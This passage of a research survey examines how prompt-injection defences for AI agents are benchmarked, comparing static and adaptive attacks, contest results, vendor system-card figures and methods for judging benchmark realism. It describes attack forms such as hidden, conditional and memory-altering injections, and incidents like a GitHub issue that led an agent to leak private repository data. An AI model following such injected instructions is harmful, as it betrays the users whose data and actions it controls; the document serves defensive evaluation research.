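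In many cells, the adaptive figure is lower than the fixed one, although an adaptive attacker should be stronger. This happens because the benchmark requires the final adaptive attack to be newly written, even if one of the attacks it started from worked better. A real attacker would keep the better one. The higher figure in each cell is therefore the better estimate of the danger, but it is still too low, because an attacker could choose the better attack separately for each target.

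CaMeL and ROPE held up best because both restrict where the details of an action may come from and don't depend on recognising an attack. On GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 67% of user tasks without a defence, 60% with ROPE and only 26% with CaMeL. ROPE comes from largely the same research group as *AutoDojo*, so an outside test would be welcome. ROPE also reduces utility more on some harder tasks. On AgentDyn with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it lowered benign utility from 37% to 25%.

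The success rate of adaptive attacks also varied with the user's request. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, they succeeded 17% of the time when the user specified everything the agent had to do, and 54% of the time when the user told the agent to carry out the instructions in a document. The size of the difference is uncertain because only four AgentDojo user tasks are of the second kind, and one of the three AgentDyn suites did not show this pattern.

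The ASR also depends on which adaptive attack is used. With the same number of trials, the best of four earlier automated attacks reached 18% against PIGuard, ten points less than *AutoDojo*, but one of the four did better than *AutoDojo* against DRIFT. A paper that tests its defence with a single weak adaptive attack can therefore report a low ASR for much the same reason as a paper that uses a template.

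### Nothing left to prevent

In the Claude Haiku 4.5 column, attacks rarely work even without a defence. AgentDyn's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same problem, known as a floor effect. AgentDojo's default wrapper succeeded in one of 389 cases (0.3%). Seven of the ten defences had a perfect score, including marking the data, which had cut the ASR on GPT-4o-mini only from 59% to 52%.

A paper that tested a new defence only on this model could report that the defence blocked every attack, even if the defence had no effect. PIGuard prevented one attack and lowered Haiku's benign utility from 70% to 47%.

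ProtectAI's detector appeared to make Haiku more vulnerable to static attacks, with 11 succeeding instead of one. The detector removed suspicious sentences one at a time, so it may have removed a wrapper that made Haiku less likely to follow the payload, while leaving the payload itself in place. This is a guess, because so few attacks succeeded.

Adaptive attacks raised the undefended rate only to 1.8%, or seven cases, which is too few to rank the defences on this model either. Finding attacks strong enough to compare defences on a resistant model takes more than six rounds.

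### Fifty per cent of forty cases

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven existing defences on two small open models, using five static attacks and six automated adaptive ones. Against PIGuard on Qwen3 4B, the most successful static attack succeeded in 6% of attempts, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded in 50%.

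The 6% figure for static attacks comes from 420 AgentDojo cases. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, so He and colleagues ran them on 40 cases in which a simple static attack had already worked on the undefended model. The rise from 6% to 50% therefore reflects both the adaptation and the choice of easier targets.

The choice of targets could greatly affect the comparison. An ASR of 6% on 420 cases is 24 successes. If all 24 were among the chosen 40, the static attack would have scored 60% on that subset, more than the adaptive one. This is unlikely, but He and colleagues do not report static results for the 40 cases, so the effect of the choice is unknown.

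Their data do allow a fairer comparison, between defended and undefended agents on the same cases. Without a defence, Qwen3 4B had an average ASR of 33.3% under the static attacks and 32.1% under the adaptive ones. The last two columns give each defence's reduction relative to those figures. MELON looks for injections by comparing the agent's actions with those in a second, partly masked run.

| Defence | Average static ASR, 420 cases | Average adaptive ASR, 40 cases | Reduction, static | Reduction, adaptive |
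|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 90% | none |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 89% | 61% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 88% | 35% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 69% | 13% |
| Repeating the user's request | 17.1% | 16.3% | 49% | 49% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 30% | 13% |
| Marking the data | 29.1% | 28.3% | 13% | 12% |

PIGuard cut the success rate of static attacks by nine-tenths but did not reduce that of adaptive attacks. Easier targets cannot explain the difference, because the undefended agent faced the same 40 cases. Repeating the user's request, a defence that needs no training, ranked fifth against static attacks and second against adaptive ones.

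The 50% figure itself deserves less weight because it is the highest of six results, each based on 40 cases, so a single case changes a result by 2.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks against He and colleagues' own defence succeeded 2.9% of the time on average and 7.5% at most, but they designed it with this kind of test in mind, and nobody else has yet tried to break it.

### What people did in competitions

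In competitions, people trying to win a prize take the place of the automated attacker. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the email contest that Damianakis and Psounis sampled. Its 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, trying to make the assistant send an unauthorised message. They knew in general how each defence worked, learned which steps each submission had passed, and faced no penalty for failure. They did not see the system prompt or the model's output.

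The assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini or Microsoft's Phi-3. It had one of five defences: marking the data, a commercial text classifier, TaskTracker (which checks the model's activations for signs that its task has changed), an LLM judge, or all four together.

Of about 371,000 submissions in the first phase, 362,000 reached the model. About 180,000 went undetected, and 7,200 of those made the assistant call its email tool. Only 3,000, under 1% of all submissions, sent the right message to the right address. Another 21,400 would have done so if a defence had not flagged them, so detection stopped about seven in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Attacks that evaded detection were also less effective, triggering the tool 4% of the time, compared with 19% for detected ones.

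The defences look much weaker when results are counted by team rather than by submission. The table covers a level on which the attacker had to extract a figure from another email. The share of teams is for GPT-4o-mini, while the last column combines both models and counts only teams that eventually succeeded.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|
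| Text classifier | 60% | 55 |
| Marking the data | 53% | not given |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 165 |
| LLM judge | 32% | 535 |
| All together | 17% | not given |

A few very persistent teams raise these averages, but the last column is still useful because one defence can take ten times as long to break as another, even when both are eventually broken.

For the second phase, Abdelnabi and colleagues strengthened the defences in several ways at once, and participants made another 90,916 submissions. None of these beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. Blocking that many informed attempts is much better evidence that a defence works than blocking a template, though this result covers only one task and one model. The attacks also seem to have become harder to detect. The original text classifier detected 60% of the successful attacks from the first phase and 43% of those from the second,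 while the LLM judge's rate fell only from 99% to 97%.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the contest on other models. Of these attacks, 32% succeeded against Meta SecAlign 70B and 23% against GPT-5, although success rates on earlier template benchmarks were below 5% and at most 0.2%, respectively. The replayed attacks were not adapted to the new models, so this is still a static test, but with stronger attacks. The attacks had presumably already worked in the contest, given how few submissions did, which makes the percentages a poor guide to how often a new attack would succeed.

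### One idea, many successes

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader contest that compared models instead of added defences. The 464 participants attacked 13 models, mostly from 2025, while the models used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it caused the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer. With duplicates removed, 8,648 of the 271,588 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

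Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, although only 0.5% of their roughly 12,000 attempts succeeded. They made about 324 attempts per scenario. If those had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the formula would give at least one break in about 80% of scenarios, or 30 of them. The successes were evidently concentrated in the weaker scenarios.

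Participants also reused attacks that worked. One person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Counting these as 63 separate discoveries would exaggerate the number of ways to break the models. But they are worse for a defender than 63 unrelated successes, because an attacker who finds one such text can reuse it across many scenarios and models.

A static test compiled from attacks that worked on weak models would make a strong model look immune. In a sample of successful attacks, none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, also worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

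Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers usually know less. But the average includes many attempts by beginners, so it is not an upper bound for a skilled attacker with the same knowledge.

### Figures from the 2026 system cards

Developers now publish more of these numbers, but they choose the attackers and the environments themselves. According to a second VentureBeat article on the card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, attacks on the model's browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Without safeguards, the rate was 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available.

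The floor effect does not apply to the drop from 31.5% to 0.5%, because there were plenty of successful attacks to prevent. How strongly the drop supports the safeguards depends on whether the attacks were adapted to them or only to the model.

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model trained to find attacks. According to August 2026 figures in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct injections from GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect injections succeeded far more often in OpenAI's tests, at 3.8% against Sol and 3.3% and 2.9% against the other two versions, Terra and Luna. The GPT-5.5 system card, from four months earlier, covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services.

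The figures of 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% for an unprotected Opus 4.8 come from tests with different attackers, tasks and numbers of attempts, so they do not show that Sol is eight times as resistant. A shared outside test is a better way to compare models. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest success rate yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that hosted Dziemian and colleagues' contest.

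### Do real attackers adapt?

Most of the known poisoned web text comes from site owners who seldom revise it, and models seldom follow its instructions. For an agent that encounters only such text, the attack success rate under adaptive attacks would greatly overstate the danger.

Retrying can also be costly outside a competition. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure leads to the attacker being caught and blocked with probability $c$. An attacker who keeps going until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

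$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)c}$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ = 2% and the defender catches a share $c$ = 10% of failed attempts, an attacker who keeps trying has a 17% chance of succeeding before being caught. If the defender catches half of all failures, the chance falls to 4%. Monitoring for failed attacks therefore protects a system in a way that neither a static nor an adaptive ASR measures.

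On the other hand, automation has made attacks easier to adapt. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, *AutoDojo* reached a 26% attack success rate after two rounds of rewriting, 28% after six and 31% after twelve, so most of the gain came in the first two rounds. Replacing the attack-writing LLM with the smaller DeepSeek-v4-Flash lowered the six-round rate only from 28% to 26%. Attackers may not need feedback from the target model either. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a summary of what had worked in their contest, without revising them. Ninety succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2.

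An attacker who can buy the same product can test attacks privately and send the victim only one that worked, so blocking repeated attempts on the victim's account would not help. Private testing is harder against a company's own agent, because outsiders can't copy its tools and instructions exactly. However, some attacks transferred between models in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, which suggests that an approximate copy may be enough.

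## How to measure the realism of a benchmark

Whether a benchmark is realistic depends on what it is used for. A test built from actual web pages may show very well what a browsing agent will read but not help anyone choose a defence. Realism can mean *resemblance*, which is how closely the benchmark's documents, tasks and attacks match those in real use, or *predictive validity*, which is how well its results predict results in real use. For someone choosing a defence, predictive validity mostly means that the defence with the best score also works best once installed.

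A benchmark can closely resemble real attacks and still fail to rank defences. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 real poisoned pages and shows them to a current model, which follows the injected instructions in two of them. The attack success rate will be close to zero with every defence, so the test can't rank them. A set of invented emails might rank the same defences correctly if the emails are hard to defend against for the same reasons as real attacks.

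Realism also has to be judged against a particular kind of poisoned document. A benchmark can resemble the mass text on the open web but not a résumé that an applicant has poisoned for personal gain, or an exploit aimed at one product. Predictive validity usually goes unmeasured. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), which covers generative AI in general, argues that developers rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes they are supposed to represent.

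### Coverage tables

The simplest method is to list the kinds of attack a benchmark contains. In November 2026, Chang and colleagues published a scheme that classifies attacks along nine dimensions, each with two categories. Several of these dimensions depend on the user's task and the system as well as the injected text, whereas the construction classes of Damianakis and Psounis depend only on the text. For example, an instruction in a document to send a report somewhere is legitimate if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but an injection if the user asked for a summary.

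The last column of the table counts how many of six publicly documented attacks fall in the second category.

| Dimension | First category | Second category | Attacks in second category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | The system distrusts the source | The system trusts the source | 1 |
| Fragmentation | One payload | Several payloads that work together | 1 |
| Visibility | The user can see the text | Hidden from the user | 1 |
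| Interpretability | A person can read it directly | Needs decoding or translation | 1 |
| Conditionality | Always applies | Applies only if a condition holds | 2 |
| Agent state | No lasting change | Changes memory, settings or skills | 1 |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to it | 2 |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the content of actions or answers | 2 |
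| User's task | Disrupted | Completed as well | 3 |

To make a coverage table, a researcher labels each case on every dimension, looking at the case together with its user task and a description of the system. The table gives the share of cases in each category and lists the combinations that never occur. Nine dimensions make 36 pairs with four combinations of categories each, or 144 combinations in all. Across nine benchmarks combined, Chang and colleagues found no example of 19 of these. Most of the gaps were among the rarer properties, with 15 of the 19 falling in the 36 combinations that pair one dimension's second category with another's.

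An LLM can do much of the labelling cheaply. Labelling 1,049 cases cost between $0.91 and $25.95, depending on the model. The definitions are harder to settle. Under the paper's rules, booking a hotel and booking a flight are different topics, but a travel company might reasonably treat them as one.

The table's main weakness is that one case is enough to count a combination as covered. It also doesn't show how common the combination is among real attacks, or whether it affects a defence. To test the effect on defences, Chang and colleagues had an LLM rewrite 40 cases from AgentDojo's Workspace suite as conditional attacks that were related to the user's task and changed only content. On GPT-5.6 Luna, none of the original attacks worked, with or without a defence. Of the rewritten ones, seven worked with no defence, eight with MELON, three with PromptArmor and one with CaMeL.

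The original cases therefore failed to reveal some real weaknesses, though these counts are too small to rank the defences. The rewriting may also have made some attacks milder. In one of the paper's examples, changing only the intended effect replaces an order to email out all the user's files with a request to add a contact address to the answer, and a model may be more likely to comply with that request.

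### Telling benchmark documents from collected ones

Researchers who generate synthetic data test resemblance more directly with a classifier two-sample test, also called a distinguishing test. The tester combines a set of benchmark documents with an equal number of collected ones, trains a classifier on part of the combined set to predict each document's source, and measures its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy close to 50% means the two sets are hard to tell apart, as *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) explains. *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the AUC instead and treats values near 0.5 as a sign of high realism.

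In an experiment in *Plausible Deniability for Privacy-Preserving Data Synthesis* (2017), two classifiers were each trained on 50,000 real and 50,000 artificial records. They distinguished crude artificial records from real ones with 73% and 80% accuracy, but both reached only 63% when the artificial records were made more carefully.

Prompt-injection researchers don't seem to have adopted this test yet. Fomin's classifier, which identified a text's source dataset 96.6% of the time, suggests that many benchmarks would fail it. A tester should compare poisoned documents with poisoned ones and clean with clean, all in the same page representation. Copies of one wording must stay on the same side of the train-test split, or the classifier can memorise them, which would be easy with the repetitive web corpus of Khodayari and colleagues. Sample size also matters, because guessing on 200 held-back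 documents scores between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time.

High classifier accuracy is hard to interpret. Many benchmark documents come from LLMs, whose text differs from real data in vocabulary, structure and meaning, according to research cited in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025). A classifier could reach 95% accuracy using those differences alone, or using dates and leftover website menus. These differences may not affect a defence, just as the shortcuts exposed by a leave-one-dataset-out test have little to do with attacks. To find out whether a difference matters, the tester can remove it, for example by deleting the menus from both sets, and check whether the defences' ASRs change.

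Low accuracy can also mislead, because a poor classifier scores 50% even on an unrealistic benchmark. Passing the test shows only that a benchmark resembles the real documents collected for the comparison, so even a perfect match with Common Crawl doesn't show that it resembles email.

### Replaying collected documents

A tester can also measure the ASR on published poisoned documents instead of imitations. Replaying the real documents requires stored copies, an agent and a user task. The tester gives the agent each document in the form it would normally receive, once with the defence and once without, and records whether the agent follows the injected instructions.

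Khodayari and colleagues replayed injections in 5,200 summarisation runs without added defences. Models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The sample held only distinct injections, so one copied onto thousands of pages counted the same as one that appeared once. To measure what a crawler would encounter, a tester would have to weight each injection by how often it occurs.

Such low success rates make replay a poor way to compare defences. If the ASR is 1.6% with no defence, a tester needs roughly 3,000 runs with a defence and 3,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the defence halves the rate. Fifty of the 81 successes came from the three small models, so a replay on stronger models would need many more runs.

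Stored copies can also be incomplete. The scam advert for "military glasses" contained instructions that appeared only after the page loaded, so a saved HTML file might never show them. The user task also has to suit the document.

### Comparing rankings

Predictive validity has its own measure, the correlation between the ranking of systems on a benchmark and their ranking elsewhere. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, recommend it for LLM agents in general. One version is Kendall's tau. For $n$ defences, let $C$ be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Then

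$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

Patel and colleagues report results from a contest for industrial maintenance agents. They use Spearman's correlation, which has the same scale. The correlation between the public leaderboard and a hidden evaluation was 0.69 for 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 for 13 teams in the execution track. The 95% interval for the execution track runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the data are consistent with anything from a fairly strong reversal to moderate agreement.

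The nearest equivalent for prompt injection is to compare one benchmark with another. The ASRs that *PIArena* gives for DataSentinel, PromptGuard, PIGuard, PromptArmor, PISanitizer and SecAlign++ yield these values, with tied pairs counting as neither agreement nor disagreement:

| Benchmark compared with AgentDojo | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| AgentDyn | 0.67 |
| WASP | −0.07 |
| InjecAgent | −0.27 |
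| Open-Prompt-Injection | −0.53 |

AgentDyn shares AgentDojo's model and wrapper in these tests, which may explain much of the agreement. With only six defences, two random rankings would also reach a tau of 0.6 or more about 7% of the time. Still, benchmarks that disagree this much can't all correctly predict how the defences rank in use. *BenchBrowser* (2026) found a similar problem in tests of general ability, where sets of questions on the same topic sometimes ranked models in opposite orders.

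Comparing a benchmark with field data would be much better, but the data would be difficult to get. A company usually installs one defence, and companies with different defences face different attackers. The logs are also biased, because a detector doesn't record the attacks it misses. A fair study would assign defences at random to similar traffic and have people examine a sample of the sessions, including those that raised no alarm. If injections were as rare in that traffic as they are on the open web, the sample would have to be enormous.

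Patel and colleagues suggest three substitutes that use only benchmark data. The tester can hold back a random part of the cases, leave out a whole subset, or reword the cases without changing their meaning, then check whether the defences keep the same ranking. With AgentDojo, leaving out a subset could mean ranking defences on three suites and checking the order on the fourth. They regard the random split as the weakest test, so passing it is uninformative, although failing it is serious.

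### Checking against incident records

Researchers can also compare a benchmark with disclosed attacks. They label each attack with the scheme used for the benchmark, then look for benchmark cases with the same labels. This gives the share of disclosed attacks that the benchmark covers.

Most of the nine benchmarks that Chang and colleagues examined contain mainly attacks that are visible, readable and unconditional, come in one piece and leave no lasting change in the agent. Only one of the six documented attacks fits that description. It was a public GitHub issue that got an agent to copy information from private repositories into a public one. One of the other five, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, waited for the user's reply to a harmless question before storing an instruction in the assistant's memory.

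Chang and colleagues chose the six examples behind the one-in-six figure because they differed from one another, and four of them come from the same security researcher, Johann Rehberger. Neither these six nor the thirteen exploits that Damianakis and Psounis examined show what is common.

A benchmark case can also have the same labels as a real incident but lack the part that made the attack work. In one of the six cases, the model only produced text, and the macOS Terminal program that displayed it then sent out the user's data. A benchmark that checks only tool calls would record that attack as failed. A better comparison would rebuild the incident with the surrounding software and test the defences against it, which takes far more effort and may be impossible once the vendor has changed the product.

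### Reweighting the scores

If a benchmark contains the right types of attack in the wrong proportions, a tester can correct its overall ASR:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{field}} = \sum_k w_k\,\text{ASR}_k$$

Here $\text{ASR}_k$ is the attack success rate on the benchmark for attack type $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of type $k$ among the attacks the agent encounters in real use. The shares add up to 1.

In this invented example, defence A is a detector that knows the stock phrases and defence B restricts what the agent can do.

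| Attack type | ASR with A | ASR with B | Share in benchmark | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock order to ignore instructions | 1% | 8% | 90% | 60% |
| Disguised text | 20% | 8% | 5% | 20% |
| False claim fitted to the task | 40% | 12% | 5% | 20% |

With the benchmark's shares of each attack type, A has an ASR of 0.9 + 1 + 2 = 3.9% and B has 7.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 8.2%, so A looks twice as good. With the shares in use, the same defences have ASRs of 0.6 + 4 + 8 = 12.6% for A and 4.8 + 1.6 + 2.4 = 8.8% for B. If the two harder types are equally common, B has the lower ASR once they make up more than 26% of attacks.

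Real defences do vary this much between types of attack. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) has 90 cases in which the attacker tampers with a decision that the user's task already involves, such as the size of a refund, with the attack written in up to six forms. Against a defence that detects and removes injections, attacks that directly state the outcome the agent should pursue succeeded 2.4% of the time, attacks that misinterpret a figure the agent has seen 9.5%, and false statements about the current facts 12.1%. A benchmark with only direct demands would therefore give an attack success rate of 2.4%. If half the attacks in use were false statements of fact and the rest were direct demands, the true rate would be about 7%.

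The hardest part is choosing the weights. The web corpus is an imperfect source for them because its purpose labels overlap and add up to 132%. The weights also depend on whether one counts injections or hosts, since bot detection accounts for 20% of the injections but appears on only 12% of the hosts. Neither figure reflects how often agents open those pages. There are no comparable counts for inboxes and company documents. Attackers can also change the weights by switching to whichever type works best against a widely installed defence.

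The formula also assumes that the benchmark's examples of each type are as hard as the real ones, and it fails completely for types that the benchmark omits. No weight can correct for a missing $\text{ASR}_k$. If the omitted types make up a share $w_0$ of real attacks, all the tester can say is that

$$\sum_{k \neq 0} w_k\,\text{ASR}_k \;\le\; \text{ASR}_{\text{field}} \;\le\; \sum_{k \neq 0} w_k\,\text{ASR}_k + w_0$$

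If the invented benchmark had contained no false claims, A's ASR in use could be anywhere from 4.6% to 24.6%, and B's from 6.4% to 26.4%, which are ranges too wide to use for choosing a defence.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of such a gap. A defence that limits which tools the agent may use, and how, left the ASR on their cases at 15.4%, compared with 17.0% without a defence. The agent needs the refund tool for its job, and the attack changes only the amount. A benchmark in which every attack calls for an extra action would not reveal this weakness.

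### MetaPI: borrowing realistic tasks

Another approach is to start from a benchmark that is already realistic in other respects. In *METAPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that turns existing tests of what agents can do into prompt-injection tests. In November 2026, they applied it to AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps; VitaBench, which simulates customer service; and Terminal-Bench, which sets command-line tasks.

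MetaPI first runs an agent on an ordinary task with no attack and records everything the agent reads and does. An LLM then works out who controls each piece of text and what an attacker in that position might want. Another LLM writes a payload and revises it for up to 12 rounds. Finally, MetaPI puts the payload into the original environment and runs the agent again.

In the paper's running example, a user wants the agent to collect shares of a dinner bill. The agent reads the payment history, where a friend who has already paid controls the note on his own payment. An attack in that note might make the agent request $300 from another guest who owes $31. MetaPI counts this as an injection because the friend has no say in what other guests owe. It would not count a résumé that only exaggerates the candidate's skills, since candidates are entitled to describe themselves, but it would count one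 that tells the agent to hire the candidate.

This rule improves on benchmarks that put any demand in any field, but it is difficult to apply. When the LLM check for rule violations is inconclusive, the proposed attack goes through. People find these judgements difficult too. Two annotators who reviewed 111 draft cases for Zhang and colleagues agreed 98% of the time on whether the outcome was harmful, but only 85% of the time on whether the user's request settled the decision against the attacker.

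MetaPI produced 183 attacks from 150 tasks. The next table lists ASRs from these tests alongside AgentDojo figures from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, all in per cent.

| Defence | AgentDojo | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 50 | 46 | 44 |
| Repeating the user's request | 28 | 21 | 25 | 22 |
| Marking the data | 42 | 25 | 20 | 38 |
| MELON | 1 | 35 | 26 | 27 |
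| PromptArmor | 0.5 | 35 | 44 | 36 |

On AgentDojo, MELON and PromptArmor were far ahead. On AppWorld and VitaBench, both simple prompting methods did better than either, although on VitaBench repeating the request beat MELON by what seems to be a single attack. PromptArmor's drop is much too large to be chance. CaMeL stopped every attack on AppWorld, but it reduced the agent's task score without an attack from 83% to 34%.

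The AgentDojo results use GPT-4o and a fixed wrapper, while the MetaPI results use DeepSeek-V4-Flash and payloads revised by an LLM, so comparing them doesn't establish that realistic tasks expose weak defences. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also took the AgentDojo figures for MELON and PromptArmor from earlier publications because they couldn't fully reproduce them. Running AgentDojo's wrapper in AppWorld, on the same model, would show how much of the difference comes from the tasks.

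MetaPI makes the tasks and the position of the attack more realistic, but it improves the attack text less. That text resembles the work of a patient attacker with a good LLM more than anything in the web scans. On VitaBench, the payloads go into the names of products and shops, and half of them are longer than 480 characters, which many real platforms would refuse. MetaPI also doesn't estimate how common each kind of attack is, and Wang and colleagues did not compare their ranking of defences with any field data. MetaPI resembles real conditions more closely than AgentDojo does in several respects, but its predictive validity is unknown.

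### Why real documents are hard to share

Nearly all of these methods need real poisoned documents, and the most useful documents are the hardest to publish. An email that carries an injection may also contain the recipient's private business, and a résumé is personal data even if its author hid an injection in it. Removing the personal details may remove what made the attack convincing. A public collection of attacks that still work would also help attackers. A tester can replace a criminal's payment address with a harmless one, but attackers could still reuse the wording.

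Many injections on web pages disappear within months, so a list of addresses soon stops being a usable test set. Researchers can keep copies of the pages, but they may not be allowed to distribute them. Damianakis and Psounis merged only datasets under the permissive MIT licence so that they could release the result, and most web pages come with no such permission.

A published test also becomes less reliable over time. Developers will train models and detectors on its documents, deliberately or because a crawler picked them up, and later scores will partly measure memorization. One remedy is to keep some documents private and run other people's defences on them, though outsiders then can't check those documents for errors. Another is to keep making new cases. MetaPI's cases cost 32 to 39 cents each, but they are generated attacks rather than collected ones.

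Most injections collected in the wild, like most contest entries, are too weak to show differences between defences on a current model. Keeping only the successful texts makes the test harder but loses information about which attacks are common. A collector could release the full sample, with frequencies, for estimating weights, and the successful subset for comparing defences.

### What an evaluation should report

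Chang and colleagues provide checklists for developers of benchmarks, defences and applications. These mostly concern coverage, including which kinds of attack the developers left out and why. Readers also need to know how the test was run. A short list would be:

- the documents, attackers and application that the result is meant to apply to
- where the documents and attack texts came from, when, and how much an LLM or the researchers changed them
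- the number of distinct wrappers, payloads and user tasks, as well as the number of cases
- the ASR for each type of attack, with the omitted types named
- the ASR, benign utility and utility under attack, both with the defence and without it
- the page representation, and how many injections survived in it
- failed runs, counted separately from resisted attacks
- whether the attacks were static or adaptive, with the number of attempts and what the attacker knew
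- any evidence that the ranking of defences holds on other data, or a plain statement that there is none
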